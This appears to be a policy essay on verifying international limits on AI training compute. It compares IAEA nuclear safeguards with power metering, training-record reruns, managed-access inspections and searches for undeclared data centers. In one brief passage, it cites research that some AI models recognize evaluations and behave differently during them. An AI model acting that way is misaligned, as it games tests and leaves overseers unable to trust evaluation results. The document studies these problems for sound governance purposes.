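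Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths and sent them to laboratories that measure the isotopes in single particles of dust. Traces of gas escape from the pipes and settle, and an operator who restores the plant before a visit is unlikely to remove every particle. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant, inspectors found two groups of centrifuges connected differently from what Iran had declared. Swipes taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, but Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA later said its information was not inconsistent with this explanation.

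These methods work because highly enriched uranium differs physically from reactor fuel. They are much less useful against an operator who secretly brings in extra uranium and enriches it to the permitted level, since every particle in the plant then looks legal. To catch that kind of cheating, inspectors following the IAEA guide rely on account books, seals and simultaneous inspections of several sites. A forbidden training run is more like this second case, because the chips do much the same arithmetic as in a permitted run, and only the total amount and the lack of authorization make the run a violation.

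### What a training run leaves behind

During a training run, chips draw electricity, give off heat and exchange data. At about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 70 gigawatt-hours. Afterwards, the operator has a trained model, some saved intermediate versions and the logs. Anyone with access can copy all of these to another building and delete the originals. Inspectors know of no residue in the chips comparable to uranium dust.

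The operator of a data center also doesn't have to rearrange pipes to change what the chips are used for, so inspectors lose the delay that gives them much of their warning at a centrifuge plant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 100,000 H100s can complete in about seven hours. Inspectors who arrived unannounced the next morning would find the chips serving customers again. They therefore have to take measurements while the chips are working, or get records that the operator can't easily falsify.

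Power meters are the simplest option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari's 2026 survey, describes them as good enough to detect heavy use, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modeling. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

Adding network traffic and measurements from inside the servers helps. The survey cites software that used such signals to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, inspectors at a site that ran 10,000 jobs would still have 500 wrong results to sort out. The operators in these tests were also not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured the software's accuracy against an operator who was. A developer can change the pattern of traffic, for example by having machines synchronize less often. The machines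 that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

### Records, reruns and accounts

Inspectors could also ask the operator what the chips were doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors examine chip activity logs and records of large training runs to check that the chips were used for the declared purpose and within the agreed limits. Since an operator could invent such records, Shavit and later researchers suggest checking them by rerunning parts of the recorded computation.

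The developer saves the model's internal numbers at intervals during training, along with the data and code for each interval. Inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the saved numbers and repeat the calculation on computers they trust. If the records are accurate, the result should be close to the next saved version. The sampling formula for missing chips also applies here. If a developer has falsified 10% of the intervals and rerunning a falsified interval always exposes it, 22 random reruns give a 90% chance of catching at least one of them.

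A rerun seldom matches the original exactly, so inspectors have to allow some difference, and a cheat could try to fake records that stay within that margin. A developer could also report one large run as many small ones. Ansari's survey cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could counter this by requiring each record to name the model the job started from, and then adding up the compute used by the whole chain of jobs.

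Reruns can't reveal a job the operator left out of the records. To find one, inspectors have to compare the work the chips did with the work the declared jobs needed. Suppose power sensors at the site with 100,000 H100s show that the chips were busy for 200 million H100-hours in a quarter, but the declared jobs account for only 130 million. The undeclared 70 million would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

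A careful operator would hide this gap by claiming that the declared jobs ran slowly. Inspectors would then have to estimate how long each job should have taken, with some error. If their estimates were accurate to within 10% of the site's capacity, the operator could hide 21.6 million H100-hours each quarter, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To detect a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimates would have to be accurate to within about 0.3% of capacity.

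Accounting for chip use is much more like measuring plutonium in a reprocessing plant than counting fuel assemblies. Operators of larger sites can hide more computing within what looks like an honest measurement error.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker and four colleagues, combines these methods into what its subtitle calls "Six Layers of Verification". It divides the inspectors' task into four questions:

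- Did the declared jobs happen as the operator described them?
- Did those jobs comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does the state have undeclared clusters?

A layer is a set of similar methods that together address all four questions. The table lists the methods relevant to declared chips.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign a record of each job | Present chips are probably not secure enough |
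| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors | Sensors measure the chips' work, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared jobs | Measurement errors can hide smaller jobs |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | A violation may need only a few loyal people |
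| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The chips themselves could provide the most detailed information, because they handle the code and data directly. But the state being inspected holds the chips and may have designed or made them. The paper reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

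Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers can add them to existing servers and design them purely for security. Engineers could also keep them simple enough for both governments to take apart and examine. Both would need to do this, because the host government would suspect that a device contained hidden spying equipment, and the other government would suspect that it reported whatever the host wanted.

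The paper argues for six layers because a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. Real layers are less independent. For example, if only a dozen loyal employees knew about a forbidden run, whistleblower programs and interviews would probably both fail. Together, the layers also have to cover all four questions, because a cheat will look for the one that inspectors are least able to answer.

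Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run because they outlined a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified. They think the three methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress in research and construction. Their evidence is a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, so the solutions are mostly designs that nobody has built or attacked. The paper considers only runs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, well above the smallest runs that the draft treaty would forbid.

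### Which methods are ready

Ansari's survey rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings below are for methods that concern what chips compute.

| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Now for heavy use, near-term for identifying AI | Unknown rate of false alarms |
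| Software that classifies jobs | Now with cooperative operators, near-term against cheats | No systematic tests of evasion |
| Training records that inspectors can check by rerunning | Needs research and development | No provably secure method |
| Meters in chips that count FLOPs | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| A tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that monitors the AI chip | Needs research and development | Strong physical security may take years |
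| Cryptographic approval of each large run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

Ansari concludes that the methods most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception, since the survey counts it among the core methods for a treaty and rates it as deployable now. An inspectorate could therefore soon confirm where the declared chips are, but most of the technology that could reliably show what they compute is not ready yet.

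Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop the necessary chip features and another four years for enough of those chips to enter use, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. According to the survey, governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which will probably remain the case until sometime between 2032 and 2036. If work began now, it would finish near the start of that range.

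Ansari acknowledges that these ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. Companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. The schedule matters less for devices that engineers can attach to chips already in use. Those devices still need development and testing, but they are a better choice for an agreement that has to start within a few years.

### Switching the chips off

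Until such methods exist, inspectors can fall back on the draft treaty's rule that chips must be off when nobody can verify their use well enough. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to apply it. An operator could disconnect a whole data center from its main and backup power, and inspectors could confirm this from outside with electricity readings, knowledge of any on-site generators and perhaps thermal cameras. Or the operator could unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors would confirm this with cameras or in person.

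Inspectors can detect secret chip use much more easily in an idle hall than in a busy one. If 1,000 chips are secretly running in a hall that should be off, the power meter reads about a megawatt instead of almost zero. In a hall where 100,000 chips are working, the same megawatt is about 1% of the total power draw and could easily pass for ordinary variation.

The drawback is the cost. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, switching off 100,000 of them loses $4.8 million a day. Hospitals or banks may also have ordinary servers in the same building, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips and other computers apart. The expense would give owners a strong reason to accept monitoring devices, but it would also give a rival government a reason to keep insisting the devices weren't good enough. An agreement should therefore specify in advance what evidence a site needs before it can switch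 back on.

Verified power-off works best for spare capacity, disputed sites and the first months of an agreement. It can't be the normal arrangement because the industry needs its chips running to provide permitted services.

### Whether there is anything physical to measure

A more basic objection is that an AI inspectorate would have nothing equivalent to uranium to measure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA can hold states to account because its inspectors count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material. No such measurement exists for an AI system's abilities. Without one, Rost writes, an "IAEA for AI" would have "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that fails the test may still have the ability. Some models can also recognize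 tests, with nearly 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites, and behave differently during them.

No test of a model's abilities can prove that it lacks one, which is a strong argument against an agreement that forbids certain abilities and expects inspectors to certify that no model has them. Most of the data center proposals instead limit computing, which Ansari's survey describes as quantifiable in FLOPs. Inspectors don't need to understand a model to establish that 1,000 H100s could not have trained it in a year.

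The reply is convincing for small sites and for halls that are switched off, where counts and meters are enough. It is weaker for large sites in normal use. Inspectors there would estimate the size of a forbidden run from power readings, records and assumptions about efficiency, and the margin of error could exceed the limit they were checking. A very low training limit would therefore be hard to verify at the largest data centers. This doesn't make an inspectorate pointless, since nuclear inspectors work with similar uncertainty at reprocessing plants.

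Measuring computing also doesn't show whether the limit is in the right place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that confirming a developer used less than the permitted FLOP does not establish that the resulting model is safe. Further training can add important abilities, and it typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original model, according to research that Ansari cites. The body that sets the limit therefore still has to judge what models can do at a given level of computing, using the imperfect tests that Rost criticizes. It can leave a wide margin for error when setting the limit, while inspectors check only whether developers stayed below it.

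## Getting access beyond the declared halls while protecting secrets

An operator could follow the rules in every declared hall and run a forbidden job in the building next door. Iraq did much the same with its nuclear program in the 1980s, and the IAEA's current rules for entering other buildings are largely a response to its failure to detect that work. An AI inspectorate could adapt most of these rules, but it would need a substitute for environmental sampling because running AI chips leaves no residue to sample.

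### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's Tuwaitha research center, near Baghdad, had dozens of buildings. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the few where Iraq had declared nuclear material, mainly fuel for its research reactors, and found nothing missing. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing a way to enrich uranium for weapons and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. Iraq was also building a large, undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

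The Congressional Research Service (2017) describes this Iraqi program as "virtually undetected" by the yearly inspections of declared facilities. It became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms forced Iraq to open its territory to inspectors from the IAEA and the United Nations.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement limits routine inspections to the accounting records and to agreed "strategic points" in a plant. The earlier inspectors had not necessarily been careless, because they had no right to look inside a building across the road just to see what was there.

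The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, which its agreements allow when the state's information and routine visits don't give it enough to do its job. But it must first consult the state, and the state must agree to any extra access, although the Board can demand urgent action if the two sides disagree. The IAEA made no such request in Iraq before the war and has rarely made one since. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993, when the IAEA asked to see the two suspected waste sites. Asking for a special inspection comes close to a public accusation, so the IAEA hesitates to ask for one over a small doubt.

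### Complementary access

The Additional Protocol of 1997 created a more ordinary right, called complementary access, which lets inspectors visit at short notice places that routine inspections of nuclear material don't cover. Baker notes that the political bar for these visits is much lower. The table summarizes Articles 4 to 6 of the IAEA's model text.

| Place | Purpose | What inspectors may do | If the state can't give access |
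|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | Make sure nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No alternative allowed |
| Mines, and stores of material outside full safeguards | The same | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records | No alternative allowed |
| Decommissioned plants | Confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a declared site | No alternative allowed |
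| Declared laboratories and equipment factories elsewhere | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take samples, use detectors, examine production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other place the IAEA names | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then look around and use detectors if the samples don't settle the matter | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

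Inspectors' rights are weakest at places the state never declared. At Tarmiya they would have had to start by wiping surfaces for samples, and could have asked to look around only if the results didn't resolve the question.

The Protocol also bars the IAEA from verifying the wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't work through a list of every building on every site. They select some places to visit and go to others to resolve inconsistencies. The state normally gets a chance to explain before the IAEA asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

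*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how South Korea wanted to limit sampling away from nuclear sites to questions that arose from the inspected state's own reports and earlier visits. The IAEA's staff objected that this would exclude public sources, and no other government supported the idea. Inspectors may therefore rely on any information they have.

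How much notice inspectors had to give was more contentious. The IAEA's first draft required 24 hours in general and none if inspectors were already on the site. IAEA staff argued that an inspector who asks what is behind a door in a control room can't reasonably be told to wait a day, though an adjacent unused building might take longer to open. Egypt later proposed 48 hours everywhere. In field trials, inspectors had reached other places on a site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The final text requires at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, or two hours if inspectors are visiting the site anyway. In exceptional circumstances the notice can be even shorter, and the IAEA alone decides what counts as exceptional.

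In return, governments got managed access, which lets a state restrict what inspectors see, including at a company's site. Under Article 7, it can do so to keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The Netherlands opposed adding "classified" information to that list because a state could classify whatever it liked. The restrictions must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. Greece wanted the text to specify who decides what is necessary, but the chairman considered this superfluous because everyone understood that the IAEA would.

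The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) lists the measures that the United States and the IAEA agreed on for American sites. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and restrict the use of instruments to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, they may admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. A data center could use all of these measures with almost no change.

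### Challenge inspections

The American list closely follows one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention gives inspectors a far wider right of entry. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

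But the procedure is slow. The state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then negotiate the boundary of the inspection area, and it has up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them in. During that time it must record the vehicles leaving the site. These terms may be good enough for a chemical plant, because its pipes and tanks are hard to remove and its residues are hard to clean up.

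No government demanded a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Demanding one is an accusation, as it is with a special inspection, and the accusing government risks finding nothing and facing a similar demand in return. The right to demand one may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure that. An AI agreement should probably include a similar right, alongside routine visits frequent enough that nobody treats them as a scandal.

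### Short notice without the Protocol

Saudi Arabia may soon accept inspections at the short notice the Additional Protocol allows, but without the Protocol's wider access. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. In July 2026 it agreed a civil nuclear deal with the United States that would let it enrich uranium. Murphy (2026), in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*, reported in September that the IAEA expected powers "very, very similar" to those in a Protocol for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing.

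The inspection terms became public in November in *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Enrichment and reprocessing may take place only on a "covered site", and inspectors can enter any part of such a site. They must give at least two hours' notice if they are already on a covered site and at least 24 hours' notice otherwise. In the 1997 negotiations, Saudi Arabia had argued for at least 48 hours. American lawmakers had not yet approved the deal when the story appeared.

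These terms would have opened the other buildings at Tuwaitha to inspectors, but not the plant at Tarmiya. Grossi called them "very satisfactory", while the Arms Control Association, an American non-proliferation group, has criticized the lack of a Protocol. The critics are right about secret plants, because a government that built one would already have broken its promise to enrich only on covered sites. Grossi's praise is weak evidence because he is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him.

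For data centers, similar terms would let inspectors check every building on a declared campus within hours, but would give them no right to enter a warehouse across town.

### Which places around a data center should qualify

A data center agreement would need the wider version, because chips are easy to move and don't need a specialized plant. The table lists places it could cover.

| Place | How a cheat could use it | What could start a visit |
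|---|---|---|
| Other halls on a declared campus | Run undeclared chips on existing power, cooling and network connections | A hall uses more power than its listed equipment needs |
| Warehouses | Store diverted chips or prepare replicas | Deliveries that are missing from the register |
| Repair depots | Collect working chips recorded as broken | An unusually high failure rate |
| Cooling plants and substations | Serve a hall that is not on the site plan | Much more capacity than the declared halls use |
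| Closed or switched-off halls | Restart them between inspections | Heat or power use |
| Large power users with no declared chips | Hide a whole data center | No convincing explanation for the electricity |

Negotiators would have to define a campus carefully. Under the Additional Protocol, the state draws the boundary of each nuclear site, though it must include buildings that provide essential services, such as waste treatment. A data center owner could keep an extra hall outside a boundary like this by building it on the neighboring plot and registering it under another company's name. A better definition would include every building that shares a power supply, cooling or a private network connection with a declared hall, whoever owns it.

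The ban on mechanistic checking is sensible for warehouses and depots, because there are many of them and most are used legitimately. It would be a mistake in the declared halls, where inspectors need to sample the chip register systematically.

At undeclared places, inspectors would need a first step to replace environmental sampling. They could measure heat and electricity from outside and ask for the site's power bills. A steelworks drawing 30 megawatts could then explain its power use by showing them its furnace. A cryptocurrency mine would be harder to clear from outside because its machines, like AI servers, draw steady power and give off heat, so inspectors would have to look at the hardware. If the state could insist on offering "other means" instead, as it can under the Protocol, inspectors might never see that hardware. The agreement should therefore guarantee at least a visual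 check wherever power readings leave a serious question.

### How much notice is tolerable

Suppose two technicians can pull an eight-chip server from its rack and load it onto a truck in 20 minutes. Ten pairs could remove 240 chips an hour, or 480 with two hours' notice and 5,760 with 24 hours' notice. The chemical convention lets a state take up to five days to admit challenge inspectors. In that time the ten pairs could remove 28,800 chips, nearly enough for the earlier 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

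Even very short notice would not catch the smallest clusters. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s, and a cluster just over that limit fits in three servers, which three pairs of technicians could load in 20 minutes. Watching the exits matters more than cutting another hour from the notice period. On a declared campus, monitored cameras at the gates could show everything that left after notice arrived. At a warehouse without cameras, inspectors stationed in the country would have to reach the gate before giving notice.

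An operator can stop a computing job in seconds and delete its records in minutes, so no notice period is short enough to prevent this. Inspectors would need power readings recorded before they announced the visit, preferably by meters that report to them continuously. A drop in power use after the announcement might then be evidence. If a building's use fell by a megawatt ten minutes later, about 1,000 chips might have been switched off, and the operator would have to explain why.

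Two hours' notice or less is therefore reasonable on a declared campus, and 24 hours' notice is reasonable elsewhere if someone can watch the exits throughout. Two of the nuclear rules would have to change. The Protocol confines visits to regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, but large data centers run all night, so inspectors would need access at night too. The state should also give its explanation while the inspectors are on their way, because a day of correspondence beforehand would give the site time to prepare.

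Private ownership could also cause delays. Argentina warned during the negotiations that access to private property might take more than 24 hours. In the United States, the government has to give the owner or operator written notice of complementary access, and if the owner objects, officials may need a warrant. A state joining an AI agreement would have to change its laws so that a court could issue a warrant within hours.

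### One visit under managed access

Suppose a campus has two declared AI halls and a third hall, C, listed as holding ordinary cloud servers. On a routine visit, inspectors find that hall C uses 4 megawatts more than its listed equipment should. At a kilowatt per chip, the extra power could be running 4,000 undeclared AI chips.

At nine o'clock the inspectors hand over a written request to enter hall C at eleven that gives their reason and lists what they want to do. They ask the guards to hold all outgoing equipment. The company asks for managed access because a bank rents part of the hall and the company's engineers are testing an unreleased model nearby.

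The company uses the two hours to turn off screens, clear whiteboards and cover labels with customers' names. The two sides agree on a route from the loading dock to hall C that avoids the engineers' offices. The inspectors leave their phones at the gate. When they want a photograph, a company employee takes it, and both sides keep a copy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected side also takes the photographs.

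Hall C has 500 cabinets. If each cabinet with AI chips holds four eight-chip servers, 4,000 chips would fill 125 cabinets, a quarter of the total. The inspectors choose ten cabinets at random and staff open them. If the hall did hold 4,000 AI chips, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one of the ten cabinets contained some.

The inspectors may also want to test a server electronically, which requires an instrument that both sides trust. The inspectorate could keep two identical testers under joint seal on the campus, which neither would ever leave. At the inspection, the inspectors pick one to use, and the company's engineers may take the other apart to look for spying equipment. Company staff pause any job on the selected server, clear its memory, disconnect it from the network and plug in the tester, which displays only the chip's type, its serial number and whether its signature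 is genuine. The inspectors touch no keyboard or storage device, so they have no contact with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Such limited displays have a nuclear precedent. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the part inside. The instruments took detailed measurements but showed inspectors only a green or red light. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the three parties never put the system into use.

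Suppose the bank refuses to open its locked room in hall C. The inspectors clamp a meter around the room's power cable and read 12 kilowatts. The room can't be running more than about 12 AI chips, so it doesn't explain the missing 4 megawatts. The inspectors learn this without seeing the bank's machines. The reading doesn't reveal chips that are switched off.

If all ten cabinets contain ordinary servers, the operator still has to explain the electricity use, perhaps by pointing to a new storage system it forgot to list, which the inspectors can then ask to see. An afternoon of managed access can settle whether a site is hiding megawatts of AI computing, but it is much less conclusive about a few racks. If only four of the 500 cabinets held AI chips, 128 chips in all, inspectors would have to open about 220 cabinets for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four.

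### Secrets, spies and inspectors

An inspector couldn't steal a model by memorizing it. A trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so a thief needs a connection to the machines. Ideas are harder to protect, because a glance at a whiteboard could give away an important training method, so covering things up matters more in the offices than in the chip halls. Inspectors would also see the guards, locks and cable routes, which would interest a saboteur. Governments raised the same concern about nuclear plants. Rosenthal and colleagues record Germany's point that some site maps should never leave the premises.

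Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also accepted the risk of letting foreign inspectors get close to secrets. Baker expects the concerns about AI chips to be manageable too, if engineers first develop secure inspection methods that protect privacy.

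The precedent is weaker for protecting AI models, because a stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto enough chips, whereas someone who steals a centrifuge design still needs years to build a plant. The United States also accepted the Additional Protocol only with the right to exclude, at its sole discretion, any activity of direct national security significance. This exclusion did little harm because the IAEA already knew that the country had nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, the same right would let the United States or China close its most advanced data center to inspectors on national security grounds. The agreement would have to replace the exclusion with managed access, which both governments would find much harder to accept.

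Past leaks suggest that people with inside access are a danger. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment program, took centrifuge designs from the Dutch contractor that employed him. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN commission that ran those inspections relied heavily on experts lent by governments, while IAEA inspectors are agency employees. An AI inspectorate should also hire its own staff, although many of the people who understand large data centers work for the companies it would inspect. It could bar inspectors from joining an AI developer for several years after they leave.

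Governments can also reject individual inspectors. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state has to accept each inspector before the IAEA can send them. The Additional Protocol treats silence as consent after three months and gives the state one month from a request to issue a visa valid for at least a year. The state can still say no, and it can have an inspector withdrawn later, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there. If Washington and Beijing each rejected the other's citizens, inspectors from third countries would have to do the work, and the inspectorate would need to train them before the agreement took effect.

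Secrets can still leak after a visit. The IAEA may not pass on what its inspectors learn, apart from limited reports to its Board and to staff who need them. The Protocol adds a confidentiality system with employment conditions and procedures for suspected breaches. It also lets inspectors send readings to headquarters, by satellite if necessary. Encrypted messages leaving a data center would alarm its security team, since they could contain anything. The inspectorate could instead send the readings unencrypted with a digital signature. The company could then read every message before it left but couldn't alter one without the inspectorate noticing. But the company would also learn what the inspectors were measuring, which could help it work out what they were missing.

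## Searching for data centers that nobody declared

Inspectors can ask to enter a suspicious building only after something draws their attention to it. On a declared campus, that can be a power reading or a gap in the register. If a state leaves a whole site off its register, somebody first has to notice that the site exists. The IAEA has relied heavily on other governments to find such sites, and an AI inspectorate probably would too, because chips leave less evidence behind than uranium does.

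### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Satellite images can show a building whose size, guards and equipment would suit an enrichment plant. Baker says analysts can also detect heat from infrared images or from roofs where snow doesn't build up. Trade records sometimes contradict a government's story. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006, and told the IAEA it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, which the IAEA later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor.

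Such evidence is only suggestive, and environmental samples are much stronger. In August 2003, inspectors wiped surfaces at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, which Iran had extensively renovated before letting them take samples. Laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. But inspectors have to know which building to sample. Baker compares their search to screening for a disease, in which doctors give many people a cheap, error-prone test and then give a precise one to the few it picks out. Inspectors use satellite images and trade data as the first test and sampling as the second.

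The IAEA has mostly learned where to look from national intelligence agencies. Baker examined the four states where it has investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips were the main or only prompt in three of them, and the IAEA's ordinary procedures were not the main prompt in any. American agencies pointed the IAEA to the sites in North Korea. Western agencies told it about Syria's reactor after Israel had destroyed the building, and named three other suspected sites there. In Iran, tips led it to the first two facilities. Baker finds a compelling case that American intelligence told the IAEA about these first, although many people credit an Iranian opposition group with revealing them. Iran disclosed its later plant at Fordow itself, reportedly after learning that Western agencies had found it. In the fourth state, Iraq, inspectors had special powers from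 the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

Four cases are a small sample, and in nearly all of them the state had no Additional Protocol in force, so they don't show how well the IAEA can search with the wider rights that a protocol gives it. But they show how much the IAEA depends on intelligence agencies, which have no duty to share anything and may be wrong, as American and British agencies were about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Other governments may also dismiss a tip as propaganda. The IAEA can check the tip and produce a finding that those governments are more likely to believe.

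### What could replace environmental samples

If an operator empties a secret data center before inspectors arrive, the inspectors will find a hall with heavy power cables and a lot of cooling equipment. That would be suspicious, but neither the hall nor any known test of its dust would reveal how many chips had been there or what they had computed.

While the chips are still in place, though, confirming a suspicion is easier than in the nuclear case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that anyone inside a large data center will recognize it immediately. Quick entry, under the visiting rights discussed earlier, is therefore the best substitute for sampling. If the chips are gone when inspectors arrive, the most durable evidence will be invoices, building permits, electricity bills and the memories of the people who built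 the data center.

The agreement could also make hiding a data center a violation in itself. Baker notes that arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow banned interference with each other's satellites, including jamming them or putting nets over mobile missiles. Some also required both sides to open roofs so satellites could see certain weapons. If an AI agreement banned disguised data centers, inspectors who found a false factory front wouldn't have to prove what the chips behind it had been used for.

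### Signals and their lookalikes

Every outward sign of a data center has innocent imitations.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Sites of about 10 megawatts or more | At smaller sizes, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| Heat in infrared images | Large sites in use | Smelters, factories and power plants |
| Grid connection and electricity use | A large, steady load day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and cold stores |
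| Construction | New buildings, substations and power lines | Ordinary data centers and factories |
| Purchases | Chips, chillers and transformers | Stock for resale, spares and other computing projects |
| Staff | Unusual hiring or travel by specialists | Permitted AI work |
| Whistleblowers | Sites of any size, and their purpose | Mistakes, grudges and planted stories |

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so one with 10,000 H100s has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, data centers of that size use rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out.

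An operator can cool 1,000 H100s with air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes and also sit on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container. Analysts can't distinguish its air conditioning in satellite images, because 43% of American commercial buildings have the same type.

The estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts comes from a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centers in satellite images. The program detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses are too few to establish a precise limit and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

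A program that finds every data center may still raise too many false alarms. Suppose a country has 500,000 large buildings, ten of which are secret data centers. An image search flags 90% of the secret sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. Inspectors would have a list of nine secret sites and about 5,000 ordinary buildings. If they then used electricity records to rule out 95% of the ordinary buildings while keeping 90% of the secret sites, the list would shrink to about eight secret sites and 250 ordinary buildings. Inspectors could manage a few hundred visits, but they can shorten the list this way only if the country lets them see reliable electricity records.

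Electricity records can help inspectors find AI data centers, which run around the clock, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. For the largest sites, the draft treaty suggests looking for transmission lines in satellite images and visiting the buildings they serve, including every aluminum smelter, to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. A site with its own generators wouldn't appear in the utility's records, and a government running a secret program could order the utility to falsify them.

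Other technical signals are weaker. The distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, so little of it is visible on the public internet. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even from an underground site, but only from nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country.

People can provide information that sensors can't, because they may know what a building is for. A large data center needs construction workers, electricians and cooling technicians as well as AI researchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI. If several of them left their jobs without explanation, an intelligence agency could investigate where they went.

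Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects and suggests paying them. The payments would be modeled on an American program for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone informing on a government would also need protection, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing may become less effective if AI systems take over most research, as Scher expects they might. Fewer people would then know about a secret project, though some would still have to build the data center and keep it running.

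### What the chip counts show

Governments can also start from the chips and work out where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks:

- preventing violations with chips that inspectors already monitor
- making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site
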